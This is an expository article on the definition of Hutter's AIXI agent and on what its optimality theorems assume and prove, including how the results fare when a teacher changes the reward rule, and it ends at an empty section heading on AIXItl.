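# What Hutter's optimality theorems for AIXI assume, and what happens to them when the reward changes

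## How AIXI is defined and where its reward comes from

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, introduced by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, receives a numerical reward after each action, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime. Hutter combined two older theories to build the model. He used sequential decision theory, which gives the best actions when the probabilities of every outcome are known, and Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction from the 1960s, which gives a way to predict when those probabilities are unknown.

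No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a definition and an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) offered optimality theorems and other arguments to support the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. How far the theorems still apply when the reward changes depends on where reward enters the model.

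### One cycle of interaction

Hutter divides the world into an agent and an environment, which exchange symbols in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$. The environment then returns a percept $x_k$, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward $r_k$. The history is the sequence of past actions and percepts.

Rewards can be rare. If the environment is a series of chess games and each cycle is one move, the environment might output a reward of 1 when the agent wins a game and 0 in every other cycle.

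The agent and the environment can both be Turing machines, the standard idealisation of a computer, joined by two tapes. The agent's program $p$ writes an action on one tape. The environment's program $q$ reads it and writes a percept on the other, which $p$ then reads. Each machine also has a private work tape, so during the interaction the environment receives no information about the agent except its actions.

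The agent's action and the environment's response may both depend on the whole history. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is Markovian, so that the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and often that it is also stationary, so that the same probabilities apply at every time step. Hutter assumes neither. He treats the complete history as the state, and since a history only grows, no state occurs twice. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) also allows the probabilities of the next percept to be an arbitrary function of the history, with the usual Markov models as special cases.

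*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) lets the environment behave randomly but still requires it to be semicomputable, which means roughly that some program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely from below.

### Policy, value and the agent that knows its environment

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. Take a policy $p$ and a deterministic environment $q$, and everything that happens follows from the pair. Hutter scores the policy by the reward it collects from cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$:

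$$V^{pq}_{km} = r(x_k) + \dots + r(x_m)$$

Here $r(x_i)$ is the reward component of the percept in cycle $i$. If the environment is random, a probability distribution $\mu$ replaces $q$, and the policy's value is the expected sum of rewards. The same mathematics applies to a deterministic but unknown environment, with $\mu$ expressing somebody's uncertainty about it. Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between zero and some fixed maximum, and a finite lifetime $m$, so that all the sums and maxima are well defined.

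AIμ is the agent that knows $\mu$ and follows the policy with the highest value. Its value after a history $h$ obeys a recursion:

$$V^{*}_{\mu}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{x} \mu(x \mid h a)\,\big[\, r(x) + V^{*}_{\mu}(h a x) \,\big]$$

For each action $a$, AIμ considers every percept $x$ that might follow, adds the immediate reward to the best value attainable afterwards, and averages these sums, weighted by the probability of each $x$. It then takes the action with the highest average. The calculation runs backwards from the last cycle, after which there is no more reward. A chess program searches in a similar way, but it uses the opponent's best reply where AIμ averages over percepts. AIμ is optimal by construction, and Hutter doesn't consider this remarkable. The hard part is knowing $\mu$, and AIμ is defined as already having that knowledge.

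One of Hutter's examples shows why it matters that an agent looks beyond the next reward. An unknown function assigns one of the numbers 1 to 4 to each of two inputs, 0 and 1, and all sixteen such functions are equally likely. In each cycle the agent picks an input, and a lower number means a higher reward. Suppose input 0 has yielded a 2. The expected result of input 1 is 2.5, so an agent that maximises only the next reward will pick input 0 forever, even though input 1 might yield a 1.

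Over a longer lifetime, trying input 1 can be worthwhile. The trial loses half a point on average, but only once. In one case out of four it reveals a 1, which the agent can keep using, and this possibility gains the agent a quarter of a point on average in every later cycle. With three or more cycles still to come, the expected gain exceeds the loss, so the agent explores without a separate instruction to do so. Genewein and colleagues describe the same effect in AIXI, which explores where it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough.

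### The universal mixture and AIXI

AIXI is what remains of AIμ when nobody supplies $\mu$. In its place Hutter puts a weighted average over every program that could be the environment. A program $q$ gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. This average is the universal mixture, written $\xi$:

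$$\xi(x_{1:k} \mid a_{1:k}) = \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:k}) = x_{1:k}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The probability of a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions, is thus the total weight of all programs that would return exactly those percepts in response to those actions. Shorter programs get more weight, in keeping with Occam's razor, but every program that fits the data keeps some weight, however long it is. The same definition covers random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

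With $\xi$ in the place of $\mu$, the recursion unrolls into a single expression. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits it on one line, which in the notation used so far reads:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[\, r(x_k) + \cdots + r(x_m) \,\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

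It is easiest to read from the right.

- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program, and $q$ is a program for it. $U(q, a_{1:m})$ is the sequence of percepts, each an observation with a reward, that $q$ returns when the agent performs the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs whose output matches the whole sequence of percepts, including those of cycles already past. A program that gets a single past percept wrong drops out for good. AIXI has no other mechanism for learning.
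- The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life.
- Each sum over $x_i$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in cycle $i$, and each $\max_{a_i}$ picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because a later action can take account of the percepts that came before it.
- $\arg\max_{a_k}$ returns the best action itself where $\max$ would return its value. AIXI performs this action, receives the actual percept, and repeats the whole calculation in the next cycle.

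The weights do not add up to one, but this is harmless here because dividing every option's value by the same constant does not change which option is best. Whoever writes down the formula must still choose the sets of possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$, and the lifetime $m$. Hutter regards only the choice of how far ahead the agent looks as significant. Genewein and colleagues are less sure that the choice of $U$ is insignificant. Changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, but they concede that this constant may matter in practice.

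Because AIXI is incomputable, Hutter also constructed AIXItl, a computable agent that competes with all programs of length at most $l$ that use at most time $t$ per cycle. Its computing time per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$, so any direct implementation can only handle toy problems.

### Where the reward sits

Reward appears in the formula for AIXI both in the square bracket, as a number to add up, and under the last sum, as part of the output that a candidate program has to reproduce. Each candidate environment therefore specifies how rewards arise, and AIXI has to infer the right specification from experience, along with everything else about its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues explicitly define an environment as a combination of dynamics and a reward function, both unknown to the agent, and AIXI's hypotheses cover all computable versions of the two.

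The agent only extracts its reward from the percept, which Hutter writes as $r_k = r(x_k)$. If percepts were strings of bits and the first bit were the reward, the function $r$ would return the first bit, and the environment would determine whether that bit was a 0 or a 1.

Before reward is added to the model, the agent and environment have symmetric roles, as two machines that pass symbols to each other. Hutter breaks this symmetry because, he writes, humans will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". In the simplest case, a reward of 1 means good or correct, and 0 means bad or wrong. He adds that the environment may also learn from the agent, though only the agent is forced to learn. The original model therefore already allows for a human teacher who watches the agent and revises her judgement.

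In his 2012 article, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain. Its reward combines a measure of its own condition, such as its battery charge, with rewards and punishments from one or more teachers. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world and would run out of power without guidance. Hutter expects even rather crude teachers to be sufficient, provided their rewards tend to favor the right behavior.

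### Three meanings of "fixed reward function"

Whether AIXI has a fixed reward function depends on which part of this arrangement is meant.

It may refer to the function $r$ in $r_k = r(x_k)$, which extracts the reward from the percept. This function is fixed, so the same component of the percept counts as reward in every cycle.

It may refer to the objective, the quantity that the agent is built to maximise. For AIXI this is the sum in the square bracket, and it is fixed too. Some versions of the theory, including the one in *On the Computability of AIXI*, discount rewards, weighting them by when they arrive. The designer sets the discounting in advance, and no percept can change it. If a teacher stops rewarding good chess and starts rewarding good checkers, AIXI still maximises the same sum, but different actions now add to it.

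The teacher has changed the reward rule, which is the way the environment, including any teacher in it, turns a history into the next reward. AIXI's definition does not fix this rule, and the agent does not know it. The rule may vary with anything in the history, including the number of cycles that have passed and the agent's own earlier behaviour. Genewein and colleagues mean this rule when they write of an unknown "reward function".

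Hutter recommends starting with simple tasks and giving positive reward to roughly the better half of the agent's outputs, so that the reward carries as much information as possible. A teacher who follows this advice has to raise her standard as the agent improves. A chess move that earned a 1 in the first week may earn a 0 in the tenth, even though the agent's objective and the way it reads the reward have not changed.

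A program must still be able to simulate such a teacher, since AIXI's candidate environments are all programs. Genewein and colleagues include changing environments that contain biological intelligences, assuming that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call this assumption widely accepted, though not entirely undisputed.

Suppose a human teacher changes the reward as the agent learns, rewarding today what she punished last month, perhaps because of something the agent did in between. AIXI's definition allows this. But Hutter's theorems have further conditions, on which environments they cover and on what counts as doing well, so we still need to check whether they hold when she sets the reward.

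## What the optimality theorems for AIXI prove and what each one assumes

AIXI's reputation for optimality rests on four results. Its predictions become accurate along the history it actually experiences. It is Bayes-optimal, meaning no policy has a higher expected value under AIXI's own mixture of environments. It is Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. And in some classes of environments, an agent built on the same principle is self-optimizing, meaning its long-run average reward per cycle matches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

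As before, $\mu$ is the true environment. Over the agent's whole lifetime, a policy $p$ has the value $V^p_\mu$ in it, and AIμ achieves the highest value, $V^*_\mu$. In 2002, Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved the Pareto and self-optimizing results for a whole family of agents. He takes any finite or countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of environments and gives each environment $\nu$ in it a weight $w_\nu$ above zero. The weighted average is the mixture:

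$$\xi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu\, \nu$$

The agent then follows $p^\xi$, the policy with the highest value under $\xi$. AIXI is the case where the class contains all semicomputable environments and each environment $\nu$ has a weight of roughly $2^{-K(\nu)}$. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\nu$.

### Accurate predictions along one history

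The convergence result extends a theorem about prediction without actions. Suppose that an unknown distribution $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, and a predictor uses $\xi$ to estimate the probability of each next bit. Solomonoff proved that the expected squared errors, added up over an infinite future, stay below a finite limit:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + c$$

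Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before time $t$, and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. If $\mu$ is computable, $K(\mu)$ is finite, so the sum is finite and its terms must tend to zero. The difference between $\xi$ and $\mu$ therefore tends to zero with probability 1.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for a sequence without randomness. The shortest program that prints the sequence, which is $K$ bits long, is one of the programs in the mixture, so $\xi$ always gives the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-K}$. This probability is also the product of the probabilities that $\xi$ gave to each correct bit. If $\xi$ kept giving the correct bit a probability of 0.9, the product would eventually fall below $2^{-K}$, which is impossible. The predictor's total error is therefore limited, and the limit is higher for more complex sequences.

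For AIXI, Hutter conditions the probabilities on the agent's actions, and the same reasoning holds because the actions are "pure spectators" in it. As the history grows, the probabilities that $\xi$ gives to the next percepts approach the true ones. The theorem assumes that the environment is computable, so that it has some weight in the mixture. It doesn't require the environment to have few states, to keep the same probabilities over time, or to let the agent recover from mistakes.

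Rewards are part of the percepts, so AIXI also comes to predict its own rewards correctly. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states that for any policy $\pi$ and any environment $\mu$ in the class, the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ approaches its value under $\mu$ along the history that $\pi$ produces. He adds that the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but not of other actions.

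Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. It always pulls the left one, which yields a reward of 0.5, and it predicts this reward perfectly. It believes the right lever yields 0.3, but that lever yields 0.9. Nothing in the agent's history contradicts this belief, and its predictions remain accurate while it loses almost half of the available reward.

Hutter recognized that for AIXI's actions to converge to those of AIμ, its predictions must also become accurate for actions it considers but does not take. He defined a class of "uniform" environments, in which the prediction error for any alternative action is at most a constant multiple of the error for the actual action. But he conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform.

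### Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality

AIXI's Bayes-optimality follows directly from its definition. The policy $p^\xi$ is the one that maximises value under $\xi$, so for every policy $p$,

$$V^{p^\xi}_\xi \ge V^p_\xi.$$

Hutter suggests we could accept this as a kind of optimality "by construction", and cites the bandit problem as a precedent. A bandit is a set of slot machine arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. The traditional Bayesian solution assumes that all payout probabilities are equally likely and maximises the expected total reward. Many statisticians regard this strategy as optimal, even though it depends on the initial assumption. AIXI replaces the uniform assumption with a preference for short programs. On this view, theorems that compare AIXI with AIμ only measure how much harder it is to act when the environment is unknown.

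Bayes-optimality also persists over time if the agent's discounting is time consistent, meaning that the relative weights of two future rewards do not change as the agent gets older. Leike notes that such an agent, on reaching a given history, does what it had planned from the start to do in that case.

The true environment $\mu$ doesn't appear in the inequality. Bayes-optimality therefore holds even if $\mu$ lies outside the class, but for the same reason it implies nothing about how much reward the agent will receive in $\mu$.

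Pareto optimality concerns the environments one by one. Hutter proves it by contradiction. The value of a policy under $\xi$ is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V^p_\xi = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu V^p_\nu$$

If a policy $p$ did at least as well as $p^\xi$ in every environment and better in one, it would have a higher weighted average, because every weight is above zero. But $p^\xi$ has the highest weighted average by definition, so no such $p$ exists. The proof uses no assumption about the environments in the class.

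Hutter also proves a stronger version, balanced Pareto optimality. A policy may beat $p^\xi$ in some environments, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. Suppose a policy loses one unit of reward relative to $p^\xi$ in an environment whose shortest program has 10 bits, and does no worse than $p^\xi$ in any other. In an environment with a 20-bit program, it can then gain at most about a thousand units, because that environment has about a thousandth of the weight. If it instead loses the unit in the 20-bit environment, it can gain at most about a thousandth of a unit in the 10-bit one.

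Hutter calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. The condition turned out to be very weak, because every policy satisfies it in the class of all computable environments.

### Why agents have no loss bound like that of predictors

For prediction, much stronger guarantees exist. Suppose each prediction leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and let $L^\mu_n$ be the expected total loss after $n$ predictions of a predictor that knows $\mu$. The universal predictor, which uses $\xi$, has the expected total loss $L^\xi_n$, and

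$$L^\xi_n - L^\mu_n \;\le\; 2\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L^\mu_n \cdot \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)}.$$

The extra loss per prediction therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant factor. If the informed predictor makes no errors and $\mu$ has a complexity of 20 bits, the universal predictor loses fewer than 28 units in total. Given such results, Hutter considers sequence prediction solved if computing time is ignored.

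He then shows with an example why no agent can have a comparable bound. There are two possible environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and two actions, 0 and 1. In $\mu_0$, an agent that starts with action 0 receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and an agent that starts with action 1 receives nothing, whatever either does later. In $\mu_1$, the rewards are swapped. Hutter calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

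AIμ chooses its actions using the true environment, so it collects $m$ units of reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles. Any other agent has to choose its first action before it receives a percept. If it chooses 0, it gets nothing in $\mu_1$, and if it chooses 1, it gets nothing in $\mu_0$. Tossing a coin gives it an expected reward of $m/2$ in both environments, half of what AIμ collects. The first reward reveals which environment the agent is in, but by then it can no longer use the information.

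A predictor never faces this problem, because a wrong guess loses it at most one unit and doesn't affect the rest of the sequence. Hutter calls environments passive if the agent's output doesn't influence them, and he expects the strong bounds to carry over to these. Hell is a trap, because no later action can recover the lost reward. A human teacher could also set a trap by withholding all further reward after a single wrong action.

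An agent can also make many errors in an environment without traps. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of $N$ possible actions is correct, and it stays correct forever. The agent can make up for a mistake in the next cycle, but it can only find the correct action by trying one after another, so in the worst case it makes $N-1$ errors. Specifying the correct action takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits can lead the agent to make about a million errors, whereas the predictor's bound was 28. The number of errors grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment, and Hutter points out that this is true of every agent without prior knowledge of the answer.

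### The self-optimizing theorem

Since no agent can do well everywhere, Hutter asks for something conditional. Call a policy self-optimizing in a class if its average reward per cycle approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class as the lifetime $m$ grows. His theorem is that if any self-optimizing policies exist for a class, then $p^\xi$, with a mixture over that class, is self-optimizing too. Formally, if there are policies $\tilde{p}_m$, one for each lifetime, such that

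$$\frac{1}{m}\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde{p}_m}_\nu\big) \to 0 \quad \text{for every } \nu \in \mathcal{M},$$

then the same holds with $p^\xi_m$ in place of $\tilde{p}_m$.

The proof compares shortfalls, the differences between the best possible value and the value a policy achieves:

$$w_\mu\big(V^*_\mu - V^{p^\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{p^\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde{p}}_\nu\big)$$

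The left-hand side is the shortfall of $p^\xi$ in the true environment, multiplied by that environment's weight. The middle sum adds to this the weighted shortfalls in all other environments, none of which is negative. The right-hand sum is at least as large as the middle one because $p^\xi$ has the highest weighted average value and therefore the smallest weighted average shortfall. By assumption, the right-hand side divided by $m$ tends to zero, so the left-hand side divided by $m$ does too.

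Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives a bound on the shortfall itself. For an environment with a complexity of 20 bits, this multiplies the bound by about a million. The average still converges, but the agent may need a very long lifetime for the guarantee to be useful.

The theorem also compares different agents, each of which plans for its own lifetime $m$ from the start, so it does not describe a single agent that improves with age. Hutter therefore proves a second version with discounted rewards and no final cycle. If there are policies whose future value approaches the optimum after every possible sequence of past actions, then the future value of $p^\xi$ also approaches the optimum with probability 1. To prove this, he has to show that the weight of the true environment doesn't sink to zero as evidence accumulates. He shows that the ratio of its original weight to its current weight never increases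 in expectation, and concludes that the ratio settles at a finite value.

### Ergodic Markov decision processes

The theorem is useful only if the class of environments has a self-optimizing policy. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. He defines a Markov decision process as an environment that is Markovian and stationary, with the last percept as its state. He calls the process ergodic if there is some policy under which the agent visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. Such an environment has no traps, because the agent can always return to a better state.

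A simple policy does well in every ergodic Markov decision process. It acts at random for roughly the first $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ cycles, estimates all transition probabilities between states, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were correct. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a lifetime of a million cycles explores for 10,000 of them and loses at most 1% of the achievable reward by doing so. Its estimates are then accurate to about one part in a hundred, so it loses about another 1% to estimation error. Both losses shrink as $m^{-1/3}$, so the policy is self-optimizing. The theorem then implies that $p^\xi$ with a mixture over ergodic Markov decision processes is self-optimizing too.

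The discounted version also requires the agent's effective horizon, the stretch of future that carries most of the weight in its calculation, to grow without limit as the agent gets older. Discounting the reward in cycle $k$ by $1/k^2$ satisfies this condition. Geometric discounting, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, does not, because it multiplies the weight by the same factor in every cycle and so keeps the horizon constant. For an agent with a constant horizon, the reward lost during a long exploration never becomes negligible.

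Hutter lists other classes that he expects to admit self-optimizing policies, including repeated games, prediction problems and some environments with hidden states. For each class, however, the theorem concerns an agent whose mixture contains only the environments in that class. AIXI's mixture contains all semicomputable environments, including Hutter's two heaven-and-hell environments, and no policy is self-optimizing in a class that contains both. The result for ergodic Markov decision processes therefore does not apply to AIXI. Even in such an environment, AIXI assigns some probability to traps that do not exist there, and may therefore judge exploration too risky.

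### Computability is an assumption and stationarity is not

AIXI's optimality theorems assume that the environment is computable, or at least semicomputable, so that it belongs to the mixture. People sometimes object that the theorems also assume a stationary environment, but neither the theorems nor Hutter's definition of an environment requires this.

An environment could reward action 0 for a thousand cycles, then action 1 for a thousand cycles, and so on forever. A short program can generate these rewards. AIXI's predictions in this environment become accurate, and its Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality are unaffected. The same is true if the switches come at random times or depend on the agent's behavior, provided a program can compute the probabilities.

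The self-optimizing theorem requires only that some policy is self-optimizing in the class of environments, so it does not require stationarity. To apply the theorem, one has to find such a policy. Hutter's proof does this for ergodic Markov decision processes, which are stationary by his definition. A class of environments with changing rewards would need a different proof.

Stationarity is not enough either. Hutter's heaven and hell environments are stationary Markov decision processes, with probabilities that never change, but no agent can do well in both because they are not ergodic. How well AIXI can do therefore depends more on whether it can recover from its mistakes than on whether the environment changes.

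All the theorems that refer to $\mu$ assume that it is a single law, fixed from the first cycle on. The environment may change its behavior, but $\mu$ must describe all of that behavior, including every change.

### Optimality in the long run

Hutter hoped to prove more about AIXI itself. In 2003, he proposed a more lenient criterion, which counts a decision as wrong only if AIμ would have chosen a different action given the history AIXI has actually produced. By this criterion, AIXI makes at most one wrong decision in the heaven-and-hell example, however much reward it loses as a result. Hutter claimed, without proof, that the proportion of wrong decisions tends to zero in every relevant environment.

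Later work on this question uses values instead of counting decisions. Let $h_t$ be the history that a policy $\pi$ has produced by time $t$. The gap

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t)$$

is the difference between the best future value available from this point and the value of continuing with $\pi$. The values are discounted and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the gap disappears in every environment of the class, and there are several ways in which it can do so.

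- Under strong asymptotic optimality, $\Delta_t$ itself tends to zero. After some point, the agent's expected future reward is always close to the best available.
- Under weak asymptotic optimality, the average of $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. The agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of its time.
- Under asymptotic optimality in mean, the expected value of $\Delta_t$ tends to zero. At a late enough time, a large gap is improbable, but in any single run large gaps may keep coming back.

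The gap is always measured from the agent's own history. An agent that enters hell counts as optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better there. In Hutter's example, every policy is strongly asymptotically optimal. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) regard this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

In a 2004 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has the property, even if all environments are deterministic. In some environments, AIXI eventually stops exploring. It then continues to predict the results of its own actions correctly, like the agent with the two levers, but never discovers that another action would have been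 better.

Orseau's result also shows that the discounted self-optimizing theorem can't apply to AIXI's full class, the class of all computable environments. If that class had self-optimizing policies, the theorem would imply that AIXI is self-optimizing in it. Self-optimizing policies must approach the optimum from every history, which is a stronger requirement than strong asymptotic optimality, and Orseau showed that AIXI doesn't meet even weak asymptotic optimality.

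### Which forms of asymptotic optimality are attainable

Lattimore and Hutter then asked whether any agent could do better than AIXI. They proved that, for computable discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal across all deterministic computable environments.

The proof uses an environment with two actions, up and down. Up always yields a reward of 1/2 and down yields 0. A strongly optimal policy has to settle on up, so after some time $T$ it never again plays down for a long stretch. A second environment is identical until $T$. After $T$, down still yields 0 until the agent has played it for a long enough stretch, and then it yields 1 forever. The policy no longer explores down for long enough to discover this, so it behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps collecting 1/2, although it could have a value of at least 3/4.

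The weak criterion is attainable under geometric discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's policy keeps a list of all computable environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits the history were true. In cycle $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a burst of about $\log k$ random actions. These bursts never stop, and they eventually become longer than the agent's constant horizon, but they take up a shrinking fraction of its time. If the agent's current model is wrong in a way that keeps reducing its reward, a burst will eventually contain the actions that expose the error. The agent then moves on to the next environment on its list, and only finitely many wrong ones come before the true one.

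This policy is incomputable, like AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable policy of the kind they consider can be even weakly asymptotically optimal, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that computes the policy's next action and rewards every other action. This result also applies to AIXItl, which is computable.

Even incomputable policies can fail when the agent is more far-sighted. Suppose the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$, so that the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age. An environment may then give a high reward only after a trial that takes as long as the agent has already been running. An agent that keeps making such trials loses too much in environments without the high reward, but one that stops making them misses the reward in environments that have it.

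Geometric discounting permits weak asymptotic optimality but rules out self-optimizing policies, even for ergodic Markov decision processes, because the two criteria apply to different histories. A self-optimizing policy has to do well from any history, including one in which somebody else chose the actions and learned nothing, so it may have to explore from scratch late. An asymptotically optimal policy has to do well only from its own history, in which it could explore early.

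### Agents that explore at random

Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing between slot machines, also works in much more general environments. In the version that *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes, the agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The agent occasionally draws an environment that AIXI would consider too improbable to test, and acts on that hypothesis long enough to find out whether it is right.

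*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the Thompson sampling agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including random ones. The environments may depend on the whole history and contain traps. If we also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, its regret grows more slowly than time. Regret is the total reward the agent has missed compared with following the best policy from the start. In Hutter's hell, it grows by one unit in every cycle.

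Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) show in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that strong asymptotic optimality is also possible. Their agent, Inq (for "inquisitive reinforcement learner"), is more likely to explore when it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty about the environment by a larger amount. Its value approaches the optimal value with probability 1 in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its horizon stays bounded.

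This doesn't contradict the 2011 impossibility result, which concerns deterministic policies. A deterministic policy's value is low just before it plays "down" for a long stretch. A random policy can have a tiny chance of starting such a stretch at any given time and still have a value close to the optimum, because its value is an average over its own random choices. Yet the long stretches can keep occurring over an infinite life. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a similar account of Inq. There is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring goes to zero while the agent's beliefs about all courses of action become accurate.

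None of these results bounds the time an agent needs, and Leike thinks concrete bounds are probably impossible for classes this large. The results also concern agents that explore more than AIXI does, so they show what is attainable but do not show that Hutter's conjecture holds.

The table lists what each result covers. The objective, to maximise the sum of rewards with any discounting set in advance, is fixed throughout.

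| Result | Environment class | What else stays fixed | Is learning guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of AIXI's predictions | All computable environments | The law $\mu$, which may itself describe changes | Yes, for the results of actions AIXI takes; not for other actions |
| Bayes-optimality of AIXI | Any; $\mu$ need not belong to it | The mixture $\xi$ | No |
| Pareto optimality of AIXI | Any | The mixture $\xi$ | No |
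| Self-optimizing theorem for $p^\xi$ | Any class with a self-optimizing policy, such as ergodic Markov decision processes | The law $\mu$; in a Markov decision process, also the probabilities of states and rewards over time | Yes, but not for AIXI's own class |
| Weak asymptotic optimality of AIXI | All computable environments | The law $\mu$ and the prior | No; Orseau disproved it |
| Weak asymptotic optimality of a policy with random bursts | All deterministic computable environments | The law $\mu$ and a geometric discount | Yes, on average over time |
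| Asymptotic optimality in mean of Thompson sampling | Any countable class of environments | The law $\mu$ | Yes, in expectation |
| Strong asymptotic optimality of Inq | All computable environments | The law $\mu$ and a bounded horizon | Yes, with probability 1 |

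## The claims that AIXI and AIXItl are the most intelligent agents

Calling an agent the most intelligent possible requires a way to rank agents by intelligence, which the theorems on prediction and long-run reward do not provide. Hutter calls a model universally optimal if no program can learn or solve problems in significantly fewer cycles of interaction. He states AIXI's universal optimality as a claim that he expects to be true but does not prove.

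To make the claim of greatest intelligence more precise, Hutter ranks policies by their expected reward under the universal mixture $\xi$. In 2007, he and the computer scientist Shane Legg defined a numerical intelligence score on the same basis. For the computable agent AIXItl, Hutter uses a different ranking, which compares programs' estimates of their own future reward.

### Hutter's order and the Legg–Hutter measure

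Let $V^p_\xi(h)$ be the reward that policy $p$ can expect under $\xi$ after the history $h$. Hutter calls $p$ more or equally intelligent than $p'$ if

$$V^p_\xi(h) \ge V^{p'}_\xi(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

The comparison includes histories that neither policy would have produced. For these, Hutter assumes that the policy takes over where the history ends. Many pairs of policies can't be ranked, because one has the higher value after some histories and the other after the rest. But AIXI ranks at least as high as every other policy, because it is defined as the policy with the highest value under $\xi$.

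Hutter firmly believes that this order captures the intuitive meaning of intelligence, but he has no proof that the order is reliable. He writes that such a proof would also prove AIXI universally optimal.

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition, according to which intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure adds up the agent's values in all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight:

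$$\Upsilon(p) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V^p_\nu$$

Here $V^p_\nu$ is the value of $p$ in environment $\nu$ from the first cycle on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

This sum is the agent's value under the universal mixture, so $\Upsilon(p) = V^p_\xi$. AIXI has the highest score because it is Bayes-optimal under the same mixture, so its high score is not independent evidence of its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI maximises the score by definition. They add that it does not earn the most reward in every environment, and that a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tasks.

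The sum includes every computable reward rule, so it covers changing rewards, but any single teacher has little effect on it. Suppose the shortest program that simulates a particular human teacher has 1,000 bits, surely a large underestimate. Her environment then adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to the score, so an agent's measured intelligence could be practically the same whether it always pleases her or never does.

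Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, makes the more general point that a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score. He also questions the preference for short programs. It makes sense in Solomonoff's theory of induction, where programs are answers, but in an intelligence test programs are questions, and longer ones should arguably count for more because they are harder. If early rewards also have the most weight, a few lucky actions in simple environments may add more to the score than good decisions in very difficult ones. However, if a measure covers infinitely many environments with a finite total weight, the weights have to shrink towards zero.

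### How AIXItl chooses an action

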